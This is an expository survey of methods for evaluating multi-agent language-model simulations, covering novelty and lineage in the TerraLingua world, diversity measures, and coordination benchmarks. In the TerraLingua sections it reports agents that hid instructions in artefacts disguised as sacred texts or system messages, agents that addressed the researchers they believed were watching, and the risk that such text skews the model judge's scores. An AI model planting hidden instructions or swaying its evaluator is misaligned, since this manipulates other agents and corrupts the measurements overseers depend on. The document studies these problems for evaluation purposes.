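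At each step an agent sees only its surroundings. It picks one action, may send a message to everyone in view, and writes itself a short note to read at the next step. Actions include giving energy to neighbours and stealing it from them. An agent can also create an artefact, a named piece of text of up to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that stays in its cell for as long as the creator chooses, including permanently. Other agents who reach the cell can read, change, take or destroy the artefact. The language model isn't trained further during a run, so any culture that outlasts an agent must be preserved in artefacts, messages or the notes of living agents.

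The researchers tested eight conditions with five random seeds each, for 40 runs in total. A run ended after 3,000 steps or when the last agent died. In the core condition, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places, and the prompt told agents that they had no set goal and could "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or do anything else they liked. Six conditions each changed one thing: agents saw their last 20 steps instead of one, had no personality traits, were not encouraged to explore, were told to create and innovate, used 10 units of energy per artefact, or could not perceive existing artefacts. The eighth condition, abundance, combined plentiful food with a 20-step history.

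### An observer outside the world

A single run can produce thousands of artefacts. To analyse them, the researchers used a model judge called the AI Anthropologist, built from two Claude models. It reads the logs afterwards and cannot act in the world.

It first reads an agent's log and tags events and longer behaviours from a fixed list, with tags such as "deception", "foraging" or "record keeping". Each tag needs an exact quotation from the log and a confidence rating. In a second pass, it checks each tag against the log and accepts, revises or discards it. It then repeats both steps for groups of agents that interacted a lot. The second pass should catch careless mistakes and invented tags, but probably not a misunderstanding that the same observer has in both passes.

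The third part is the novelty score, which the observer assigns to each new artefact on a scale from 0 to 5 after receiving every earlier artefact with its score. A 0 means the new artefact repeats an existing theme or purpose, however different the wording, and a 5 means no meaningful overlap with anything before it. The researchers average the scores from five attempts. In novelty search, researchers must make the difficult choice of which numbers to use to describe a behaviour. Here, that choice is left to the judgement of a language model, which can recognise that an agent has founded a religion.

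Last, the observer traces the ancestry of each new or edited artefact. It sees what the creator was reading, remembering and thinking at the time, along with a list of possible influences. It picks the ancestors and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the main analysis of lineages keeps only links rated at least 0.7. An artefact can have any number of parents, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of ancestors.

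The researchers compared the observer's analyses with human assessments, and they accept that it can misclassify events. Agreement about tags such as "reproduction" would also say little about novelty, where people themselves disagree. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model judge of novelty on 98 research ideas that human experts had already rated from 1 to 10. It found agreement comparable to that of an earlier system, Agentic Reviewer, for which the correlation was 0.41 between two humans and 0.42 between the model and humans. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, and 0 none.)

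So a model judge may be about as good as one more human rater, which is not very good. The 2026 test also compared its judge with the combined score of several humans, but compared humans with each other in pairs. This favours the judge because a combined score is less noisy than one person's score. If two raters correlate at 0.41, a third, similar rater would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of their scores. Averaging five attempts by the same model reduces random variation but keeps any taste the model has.

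### What a score of 5 means

One of the first artefacts in TerraLingua was a note that read "Hello, I'm alive!". The observer gave it a 5, the highest possible score.

The score of 5 was correct by its own definition, because the note appeared at step 0, when the repertoire was empty and there was nothing to overlap with. A later agent who wrote the same words would probably score 0. The score does not measure whether the note was creative or useful, or whether it influenced anyone. It also does not measure novelty outside the run, and greetings are among the most ordinary things a language model can write. The observer's instructions forbid comparing artefacts from the same step, so if all 20 agents had opened with a greeting, all 20 could have received a 5.

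Another early artefact, "dominance marker 1", which claimed an area and threatened trespassers, scored 4.8. But in seven of the eight conditions, every prompt included a number for how dominant the agent's personality was, with "assertive, controlling" at the high end. The observer compares artefacts with each other, not with the prompts, so an idea taken almost directly from the prompt can count as highly novel the first time an agent writes it down.

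At step 369, in a world that already had many artefacts, an agent left the words "I will not be forgotten" and scored 4 for novelty. A high score is harder to get at that point, so it is more informative than the same score at the start. Researchers should therefore not compare average novelty between a short run and a long one without some adjustment.

### More novelty, shallower lineages

In every condition, most artefacts scored 0 for novelty. Highly novel artefacts, defined as those scoring above 4.2, were about five times as common in the abundance condition as in the core condition. Yet the lineages under abundance were shallower and the artefacts less complex. The table also includes the condition in which nobody could read artefacts.

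| | Core | Abundance | Unreadable artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly novel artefacts | 0.21% | 1.06% | 0.12% |
| Deepest lineage (average of runs) | 175 | 102 | 51 |
| Complexity score | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Steps until the population died out or the run ended (average) | 1,671 | 419 | 2,251 |

Abundance would rank well ahead on novelty alone, but the researchers conclude that its extra novelty came from noisier writing and that culture accumulated better in the core condition.

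The last row of the table weakens part of this argument, because populations under abundance lasted only a quarter as long. If highly novel artefacts cluster near the start of a run, when the repertoire is small, a run that stops early will have a higher share of them even if its agents are no more inventive. If the populations produced artefacts at equal rates, the difference in length alone could produce a fourfold gap, close to the fivefold gap in the results.

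Run length also affects depth, because lineages have more time to grow in a longer run. Per 100 steps, the deepest lineage grew by about 24 links under abundance and about 10 in the core condition. The condition with scarce food and a 20-step history reached a depth of 200, the greatest the researchers report, in less than half the time of the core runs. This result is hard to reconcile with their view that a longer history harms cultural development, although the longer history did shorten the life of the population. It also suggests that the longer history did not cause the shallow lineages under abundance, because the scarce-food condition had the same history length.

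The researchers also looked for hubs, which are artefacts with more than 30 links to ancestors and descendants. Hubs were common in the core condition and rare or absent under abundance. The largest hubs appeared when the prompt told agents to be creative, in runs that averaged only 108 steps, so run length cannot explain the lack of hubs under abundance. Agents in the core condition probably reused each other's work in a more concentrated way. The novelty shares and depths are weaker evidence for this, and a comparison of the first 400 steps of every run would be more convincing.

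Populations in TerraLingua's condition with unreadable artefacts lived longest and produced a great many artefacts, but their deepest lineages averaged only 51 links. Long survival and high output are evidently not enough to produce deep lineages if agents cannot read what others have made. This condition is also the closest TerraLingua comes to Bedau's neutral shadow. Some of the 51 links may be real, because ideas could still travel through messages and private notes, while others may be cases where the observer mistook similar wording for descent. A depth of 51 is therefore a more sensible baseline than zero.

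For agents told to be creative, the published share of highly novel artefacts is 0.19%, which seems too low. These agents made 9.62 artefacts each and had almost no children, so a typical run should contain about 200 artefacts. The first artefact in every run ought to count as highly novel, and it alone would be 0.5% of the total. The published figure may be lower because the researchers also counted edited versions as artefacts. If so, agents who often revise each other's work lower their own novelty share, even though revision is how culture accumulates.

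### Why the measures belong together

TerraLingua argues that novelty is evidence of open-ended development only if it comes with persistence, deeper lineages and rising complexity. Each of these can be high for its own uninteresting reasons.

Randomness easily produces novelty. In the standard illustration, the noisy television, a learning agent rewarded for unexpected observations may keep watching a screen of static because each frame differs unpredictably from the last.

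Complexity is not a good safeguard against this. The researchers' complexity score combines four properties of a text: how rare its words are, how large it remains after compression, how deeply its sentences nest, and how surprising it is to GPT-2, an older language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the surprise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})},$$

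which averages how unlikely GPT-2 found each token $w_i$ after reading the ones before it. A string of random letters would do well on at least three of the four. It compresses badly, it is highly surprising, and a word that never occurs in the reference text (Wikipedia) automatically gets the highest rarity value. Compressed size also grows with length, so agents could raise it by writing more.

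Noise rarely has descendants, so it affects measures of persistence and lineage depth less, but copying can inflate them. After Cognizant AI Lab opened a version of TerraLingua to the public in July 2026, one creed included an instruction for every agent that read it to copy the message into everything it wrote. According to the lab's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026), the creed spread to 587 artefacts, 128 agents and seven family trees. It would score highly on a count of copies, although it added little besides those copies. Survival alone is even weaker evidence that novelty is accumulating, because a creator can make an artefact permanent without using extra resources.

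In the same week, the descendants of one agent wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations, in forms from haiku to sonnets, and other agents read them an estimated 127,000 times. Counting reads as well as copies is useful because it shows that agents came across the poems. But agents see the text of any artefact in their cell, so some readers may only have been passing through it.

The timing of the measurement also matters. The lab planted a joke scripture about how to rank well in searches by language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded its six commandments into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A rival faction then destroyed 98.6% of the scripture in about 1,200 steps. A count of surviving texts would have peaked and then fallen sharply, but the depth of the deepest lineage would not have fallen, because destroying a text does not remove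 it from the history.

Accumulation can also harm the agents. In one run that Cognizant AI Lab describes, an artefact at step 0 advised caution because of unknown dangers. Agents edited and re-created the warning until, at step 35, it described all food areas as fatal. They gave each other energy to create more warnings, stopped collecting food, and starved with plenty of food around them. The warning persisted, had many descendants and changed what the whole population did, so by those standards it was one of the most successful ideas in TerraLingua.

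Similar processes can hold a group together. Another community built an energy-sharing system around an artefact called CollaborationStrategy01, which lasted for more than 35 generations. When one agent spread misleading artefacts, others destroyed them, repeated the original rules and took energy from the offender. Lineage depth would not distinguish this community from the one that starved, so researchers also need to measure how the agents are faring.

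The researchers give no rule for cases where the four measures conflict. For example, the agents told to be creative had the highest complexity score of any condition, 0.73, and the largest hubs, but their populations died out first. Artefacts in the research version are also only text and cannot change the physical rules of the world, a limit that none of the measures would detect. The designers therefore accept that any open-endedness is confined to what agents think and say. In Taylor's terms, nothing the agents write can add a new kind of food or tool.

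### Should anyone reward novelty?

Chen and colleagues ask evaluators to look for unanticipated behaviour, but they also want designers to treat unpredictability as an objective. They would judge agents partly on their ability to "generate, reshape, and outgrow" the definitions of their tasks. Looking for novelty is much safer than making it an objective, because researchers can look for it without giving agents any reason to produce it.

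The best argument for such an objective comes from novelty search. If nobody knows which steps lead to an ambitious result, selecting for progress towards it may discard the candidates that would have reached it. Chen and colleagues instead cite two reviews of agent simulations for the claims that unpredictability allows more complex behaviour and new kinds of cooperation. Even if both claims are true, they show only that unpredictable systems can produce useful things, and pure noise would also meet the objective.

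The other objection is that agents, or the people who tune them, will exploit any measure they have a reason to raise. An agent could get a high score from TerraLingua's observer by writing every artefact on a different random subject, which would avoid repeating themes without contributing to anything.

TerraLingua offers some indirect evidence here, from a condition in which the prompt told agents to create and innovate. The instruction carried no reward and asked agents to balance innovation with survival. They wrote more artefacts each than agents in the core condition, but neglected food and hardly reproduced. No founder could live beyond 100 steps and the populations lasted 108 on average, so they ended roughly with the first generation. Their share of highly novel artefacts was 0.19%, slightly below the 0.21% for agents without the instruction. By this measure, the instruction did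 not make the agents' writing more novel, though the uncertainty about how the researchers counted artefacts applies here too.

The objection about gaming does not apply within a run if the observer's scores never feed back into it. In TerraLingua, agents cannot see their scores, and the scores do not affect what they gain or lose. The researchers also developed the observer's tags and scales from early exploratory runs and fixed them before the main analysis, which leaves less room to adjust the measure to the results. Neither precaution helps with noise, because a high score for a meaningless artefact is just as wrong when the agent was not trying to get it.

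People can also feed novelty measurements back into the simulation when the software does not. A team that changes its prompts until novelty scores go up is rewarding novelty, even if the agents never receive the scores. In the public version, visitors can read the observer's analysis while the world is running and then release their own agents and artefacts. They can therefore learn which ideas spread and design their next agent accordingly.

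Agents may write for an audience even if they never see a score. Cognizant AI Lab reports that some agents concluded they were in an experiment and addressed the researchers they believed were watching. Others hid instructions in artefacts that looked like sacred texts or system messages, to influence whoever read them next. The observer is also a language model and reads the same artefacts to score them, so hidden instructions could affect its scores. Researchers could test how much this matters by planting artefacts that contain a request for a score of 5 and checking whether the observer gives it.

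## Measuring diversity among agents and between runs

Unlike novelty, diversity is a property of a collection of behaviours. Researchers apply the word to three kinds of collection: what all the agents do at one time, what a single agent does over time, and how several runs of the same world turn out.

A simulation can have a lot of one kind of diversity and none of another. In the naming game with the letters F and J, the agents within each population all came to use the same letter, but some populations settled on F and others on J. With Q and M, there was no diversity among agents or between runs. Diversity over time is a separate kind, since ten agents could all change strategy every day and still end up using the same one.

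How much diversity is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Researchers want repeated runs to agree if they hope to report a general finding, but want some runs to differ if they are asking whether a society could have developed differently.

### Counting types of behaviour

Suppose ten agents use four strategies, with seven agents using the first and one using each of the others. A plain count gives 4, the same as for a population spread evenly over the four. Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, also takes into account each strategy's share of the agents, $p$. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the strategy of an agent picked at random. Here, $H = 0.7 \times 0.357 + 3 \times (0.1 \times 2.303) \approx 0.94$, while an even spread gives $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

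The size of an entropy such as 0.94 is hard to judge, so ecologists use its exponential, $D = e^H$. This is the effective number of types, meaning the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. The 7–1–1–1 population has about 2.6 effective strategies, and the evenly split population has 4. The same formula works for runs. The 40 naming games with F and J, which split 24 to 16, had 1.96 effective outcomes, and those with Q and M had 1.

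A single diversity number doesn't show the shape of the distribution, and it depends on what the researcher counts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, even though 80.5% of the responses used a river. Some responses offered several metaphors, and every one counted. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. It helps to report the share of the most common type as well.

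### Allowing for similar behaviours

Agents mostly produce text, and two texts are rarely identical. If each of the ten agents posts an explanation of its strategy in its own words, and seven of the posts describe the same strategy, a count of distinct posts is still 10. The effective number is also 10, because each post counts as a separate type.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that deals with this. The researcher first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones, and enters the similarity of every pair of the $n$ items in a table, the matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are numbers that add up to 1 and act like the shares of distinct groups, so the entropy formula applies to them:

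$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

If the seven posts count as identical and the other three as unrelated to any other post, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is again 2.6. If the seven are rewordings with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the score is 3.5, which is slightly too high but much closer to the truth than 10. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to rare types.

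Many researchers instead report the average distance between pairs of texts, which is simpler but levels off quickly as the number of types grows. With two, four and eight equally common and unrelated types, the average distance is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, whereas the Vendi score doubles each time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. Average distance ranked the sets less accurately than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. Graph entropy, which is calculated from a network of the texts, was the best measure overall. No measure responded to only one of the three properties.

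All these measures need a way to compute similarity, usually an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The choice of model affects how well a measure works. Su and colleagues found that average distance was a weak measure of diversity with one embedding model and a reasonable one with another, and that an embedding built to capture writing style could not detect variety in topics.

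The Vendi score also depends on the scale of the similarities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Ten texts that are all 0.7 similar to each other have a Vendi score of only 3.2. Such scores can still show which of two populations is more varied, but a score of 3.2 doesn't mean that ten agents had three ideas between them.

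### Less varied than people

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with data about people. All fourteen checked whether the average matched, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variance than among people. In one of them, players guessed two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people do. The reviewers selected the studies and argue that models act as an "average persona", so seven in nine is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. It matters more that five studies did not check the variance, because a simulation can match the human average even if every agent gives the same answer.

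A more direct comparison comes from Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, who gave 301 people and 16 language models the same twelve tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Their measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If $m_r$ of $N$ respondents give answer $r$, it is

$$A = \sum_r \frac{m_r}{N} \times \frac{m_r - 1}{N - 1},$$

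which is 47% for the 7–1–1–1 population.

| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Rewarded for giving a different answer | 4% | 27% | 8% |

This is the right comparison for simulations, because they use copies of one model to represent different people. It is a little unfair to the models, though, since one person asked to name a city 50 times in a row, with no memory of earlier answers, might also repeat themselves. Mixing different models narrows the gap but does not close it. When the researchers asked the models to write down 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, so the models were able to give more varied answers.

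SimBench covers many more topics. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, from surveys to moral dilemmas, and tested how well 45 models could predict the way a group of people would divide. The score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If people divide 70 to 30, a prediction of 80 to 20 scores 50, one of 90 to 10 scores 0, and one of 100 to 0 scores −50. A model can therefore identify the majority view correctly and still do worse than an even split. (In practice, the researchers average the denominator over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

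The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better. More relevant to diversity is how training affected the scores. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as human opinion became more divided, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in training: the first stage rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while the later stage rewards it for finding the single best answer.

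Tuning helped less where people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.942. This figure seems to describe averages over groups of questions, and individual questions will be less predictable. The researchers read the raw models' answers from their internal probabilities but asked most tuned models to write down percentages, so some of the difference could come from the method. Even a model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split on a question may give the majority answer every time when it plays a hundred different citizens.

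Similarity across models has attracted the most attention. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the researchers cautioned that this was not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is much smaller than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

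Long conversations between agents also seem to cover a narrower range of ideas than human ones. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped drifting further from its starting point. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length drifted further and had higher Vendi scores. A single model responding to its own output showed a similar slowdown, so interaction between agents may not be the cause. The agents also received no outside input, whereas agents in a simulated town receive news and respond to events such as changes in the weather or fires.

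Adding agents may not increase diversity much. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied groups generating ideas, the average Vendi score rose from 3.09 to 3.32 as groups grew from three agents to seven.

### Personas that change the wording

The usual remedy for uniform agents is to give each one a different persona. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that this varies the prompts but does not ensure lasting differences in behaviour, and that pushing harder for distinctive roles can produce caricatures.

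*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) separates the effects of model and persona by swapping personas between models. The agents posted and commented on a simulated social network, with personas taken from real AI agents on the platform Moltbook. Personas changed the agents' wording enough for an analysis of vocabulary to identify an agent's persona 33% of the time, 14 times better than chance, but the same analysis identified the underlying model 92% of the time. In networks with four models, the persona explained 5.6% of the variance in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the model explained 31.7%. On data held back from the analysis, the persona had no predictive value.

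Those personas would have scored well on a vocabulary-based measure of diversity, but that variety made little difference to who got attention. Personas might matter more for what an agent chooses to do than for the comments it receives, but the evidence is mixed. Ballestero and colleagues gave models the age, occupation and other characteristics of their human participants, which brought the answers closer to those of people but left the models clearly worse at avoiding each other's choices. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variance in behaviour than the persona did. It also cites studies in which models' answers to personality questionnaires did not match their behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor way to check whether personas have worked.

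### Noise that looks like diversity

A language model picks its words partly at random, so identical agents can behave differently by chance. For example, suppose there are two towns in which ten agents each go to either the market or the library every day. In the first town, every agent decides by a coin toss. In the second, five agents always go to the market and five always go to the library. On a typical day, both towns have about two effective destinations, but only the second has agents that differ from each other.

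Repeated observation separates the two cases. Let $H_{\text{all}}$ be the entropy of all choices pooled over agents and days, and $\bar{H}_{\text{own}}$ the average entropy of each agent's own choices. Then

$$D_{\text{between}} = e^{H_{\text{all}} - \bar{H}_{\text{own}}}$$

is the effective number of distinct kinds of agent. It is 1 for the coin-tossers and 2 for the town with fixed habits. With only a few days of data, chance differences between agents push the value up, so a researcher should also compute it after shuffling the agents' names within each day, as a null model.

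Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, can widen its vocabulary while reducing variety in meaning. When Kong and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold. But the distance in meaning between the start of a conversation and its later stages fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. In another test, they trained a model to produce more diverse output. The distance between runs increased, but the transcripts showed that this was because each run had degenerated into a different piece of repetitive nonsense.

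Runs can differ greatly even when the text makes sense. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain, in which small changes in orders tend to grow as they pass from one company to the next. The researchers reran games with the same prompts, random seeds and settings. In one game, the factory's amplification of orders went from 6.9 to 113.4 only because the model had sampled different words. Such variation was enough to reverse a conclusion about the effect of a fire, which hardly mattered in the first round of games but seemed to multiply one model's amplification by about six in the second.

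A result can repeat reliably in one configuration without carrying over to another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of the 37 quantities they tracked stayed stable. Some pairs of agents formed lasting contacts in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' sociability would predict. When the researchers changed the model or the set of personas, pairs no longer recurred more often than the stricter of their two chance baselines predicted.

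### Agreement that looks like a loss

Diversity also falls when agents agree for good reasons. If ten agents working on an arithmetic problem all reach the correct answer, the drop from several effective answers to one is a success. The 98% approval rate in Claude's world is similarly ambiguous, because the proposals may have been good.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, avoided part of this problem by choosing contested questions with no correct answer. In their experiment, 25 agents discussed a question for ten rounds, and a separate model rated each agent's position from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). For every group, the researchers also ran the same agents alone, each reading only its own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, but the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance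 on average. Without the solo runs, conformity would have appeared to explain the groups' entire loss of variance.

The groups also tended not to settle on a middle position. In 53 runs, every agent with a position ended up on the same side. Persuasion by better arguments could still explain some of this, and the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers could apply the same method to a vote by copying each agent just before the ballot and asking the copy to vote without seeing anyone else's choice. Near-unanimous approval among the copies would rule out pressure from the other votes as the cause. It would not amount to ten independent reviews of the proposal, because ten agents running on one model share the same training and are likely to share the same mistakes.

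Apparent agreement can also hide differences. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) built personas from 41,300 Moltbook posts and placed them in a discussion. Agents of different types settled on the same stated position while holding views that would be incompatible in practice, so a similarity score for their statements would have indicated consensus.

### A reference, and differences that last

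A diversity score has to be compared with something. If a simulation is meant to represent people, the reference should be the distribution of human behaviour in the same situation, including its spread. Such data are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human metaphors online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. Ballestero and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, hid instructions in the page to catch AI tools, and recorded when participants switched tabs. If the simulation is not about people, solo runs of the same agents are a more suitable reference.

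Researchers also need to check that differences between agents persist and affect what happens. Alisch and colleagues tested this by saving agents partway through a run and giving one agent the persona or the accumulated memories of another. Either change moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memories having slightly more effect. The differences between these agents were evidently more than momentary, and much of the difference had developed during the run. The result also shows that personas can shape behaviour in some worlds, even though they had little effect on Roytburg and Ippolito's network.

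Researchers could run a similar test on the whole population by replacing every agent with a copy of the most typical one and running the world again several times. If the results stayed within the normal range for repeated runs, the variety among the original agents had made no detectable difference. The results would be most likely to change where agents had divided up the work, since different roles are one way for a group to achieve more than its members could separately.

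## Judging coordination from the record of a run

Coordination is how well agents fit their actions together. Good and bad teamwork can produce the same task score, so the record of a run is much better evidence of coordination than the score.

Researchers score coordination from a trace in two main ways. They can ask a model judge to grade the messages and plans, or they can count particular events, such as duplicated actions and unanswered requests. A judge adapts easily to new tasks. Counts take more work to define, but anyone with the trace can check them.

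### Signs of good and bad teamwork

Duplicated work is probably the easiest sign of poor coordination to recognise. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studies pairs of agents that move objects around a simulated space, and tests whether they duplicate work because they lack information about the objects. When the agents had perfect knowledge of every object, about 94% of the redundant work remained in one comparison and 86% in another. The agents still picked the same object because neither knew what the other was going to do.

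The wording of requests matters too. In *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work together in simulated physical environments, concrete requests to grab, check or place something brought the largest gains. Dividing responsibility by room or subtask helped only slightly when agents could work in parallel, and was associated with worse results when the work had to be done in sequence. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pairs of coding agents. Successful pairs made specific commitments that a partner could check without seeing the work, and both agents confirmed who would do what.

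Agents also have to recover from each other's mistakes. In *MECoBench*, messages that corrected a partner were associated with lower success but more progress on the task. Success was probably lower because agents correct each other when something has already gone wrong, so a researcher who looked only at success might conclude that corrections do harm. Agents assigned to catch errors also miss many of them. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives each agent a separate role, the verifier agents had a false-accept rate of 49%.

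Coordination takes extra time and work even when it succeeds. In the human part of *TeamBench*, people working alone took a median of 11 minutes and six actions per session, while teams of three took 26 minutes and 39 actions. Language-model agents need extra model calls and longer prompts to coordinate.

### Asking a model for a grade

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge to grade teams in six settings. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults or writing software. The other two are bargaining and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the killers among them. The judge grades communication and planning separately, each from 1 to 5.

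To grade communication, the judge receives the task, the agents' profiles and relationships, the task results and all the messages. The rubric covers whether messages were clear, whether they suited the sender's profile and relationships, and whether they helped the agents decide and make progress. A 5 requires outstanding, precise communication, a 3 allows some vagueness, and a 1 means the messages were largely confusing. If the agents send no messages, the grade is 0. To grade planning, the judge receives the profiles and the plans from every round, and considers whether roles and assignments were clear, the workload was reasonable and the plans worked. The coordination score is the average of the two grades, multiplied by 20 to put it on a scale of 100.

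The planning judge has to decide whether the plans led to progress, but it receives no separate list of results and must rely on whatever the plans mention about earlier rounds. Neither rubric includes a count of duplicated actions or ignored requests. The planning rubric also rewards clear roles and assignments, which resemble the broad divisions of responsibility that helped little in *MECoBench*.

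A separate measure, the key performance indicator (KPI), credits individual agents. After each round, a model decides whether the team has reached a milestone and names the agents that contributed. For $N$ agents and $M$ milestones, with $n_j$ the number of milestones credited to agent $j$,

$$\mathrm{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

Zhu and colleagues found that the KPI fell as research teams grew from one agent to seven. They attribute this to the greater complexity of collaborating in a larger team, but at least part of the fall probably comes from their prompt for research tasks, which limits the model to naming the top two or three contributors. A team of seven can therefore score at most 3/7, or 43%, however well it works, while a team of three can score 100%.

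Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with people only in Werewolf. Six annotators graded 60 tasks, two people to a task, with the same instructions and material as the judge. For each language model, the average communication grades from people and from the judge differed by between 0.05 and 0.61 points. (The text of the paper gives the largest gap as 0.38, but its table shows GPT-4o-mini with 3.61 from people and 3.00 from the judge.)

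A gap of 0.61 on a five-point scale is nearly half the 1.32-point range of the human averages for the five models. People ranked GPT-4o-mini third, but the judge put it level with the model they ranked last. The human and machine averages correlate at about 0.72 for communication and 0.81 for planning, but with only five models, correlations of that size could arise by chance. The annotators also saw the same material as the judge, so even perfect agreement would not show that either was measuring coordination.

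### Matching requests with actions

In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark based on a cooperative cooking game, each agent has its own workspace and set of actions. Neither agent can finish a dish alone, so they have to exchange ingredients and messages. A delivered dish therefore proves that the agents cooperated to some extent, but not that they would have done so given a choice.

*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 extension of the game, adds kitchens in which either agent could finish the dish alone, so the reason to cooperate is efficiency. The number of steps a single agent needs can then serve as a baseline for the pair. If one agent needs 40 steps for a dish and a pair also needs 40, the second agent has saved no time, even if the pair never fails. An ignored request is also less serious than in the original kitchens, where it could block the dish. The agent that asked can do the job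 itself, and its partner may be right to carry on with something more urgent.

Besides success, the extension assesses how much work is redundant, how promptly partners respond, whether messages are useful, and whether performance holds up with a different partner. It follows communication through the trace to see what came of it. Across three families of language models, high task success often came with redundant actions, late or unfulfilled requests, and corrections from the verifier that guides execution. Performance also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting agents to reason about what their partner knew or wanted improved some measures but did not reliably remove the problems.

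Researchers who match requests with actions have to decide what counts as a request, which action fulfils it and how long the partner has to respond. If the deadline is one step, a cook who finishes chopping first is counted as ignoring the request, but if it is 20 steps, a cook gets credit for fetching an onion that it would have fetched anyway. To estimate how often such coincidences happen, researchers could build a null model for responsiveness by matching the requests from one run with the actions from another, where no agent could have received them.

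Suppose two pairs of agents each deliver a dish in 20 steps. Each pair takes 40 actions, counting waits, and makes eight requests. An action is redundant if it repeats work the partner has already done.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dish delivered | Yes | Yes |
| Steps | 20 | 20 |
| Redundant actions | 2 of 40 (5%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Ignored requests | 0 of 8 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The two runs would get the same task score, even if the score accounted for speed. The rates show that the second pair wasted more than a fifth of its actions on repeated work and that its requests for help succeeded only half the time. Somebody trying to improve that pair could look up the four ignored requests in the trace and find out whether the partner misunderstood them or had a good reason to refuse. The pair might also fail in a kitchen where the dish depends on a reply, though establishing this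 would take more than one run.

The first pair used 38 non-redundant actions to do what the second pair did with 31, so the rates do not show that it was more efficient overall. It must have lost about seven actions in some other way, perhaps by waiting or taking longer routes. Researchers should therefore count waiting as well. They should also report the number of requests, because an agent that makes no requests cannot have any ignored.

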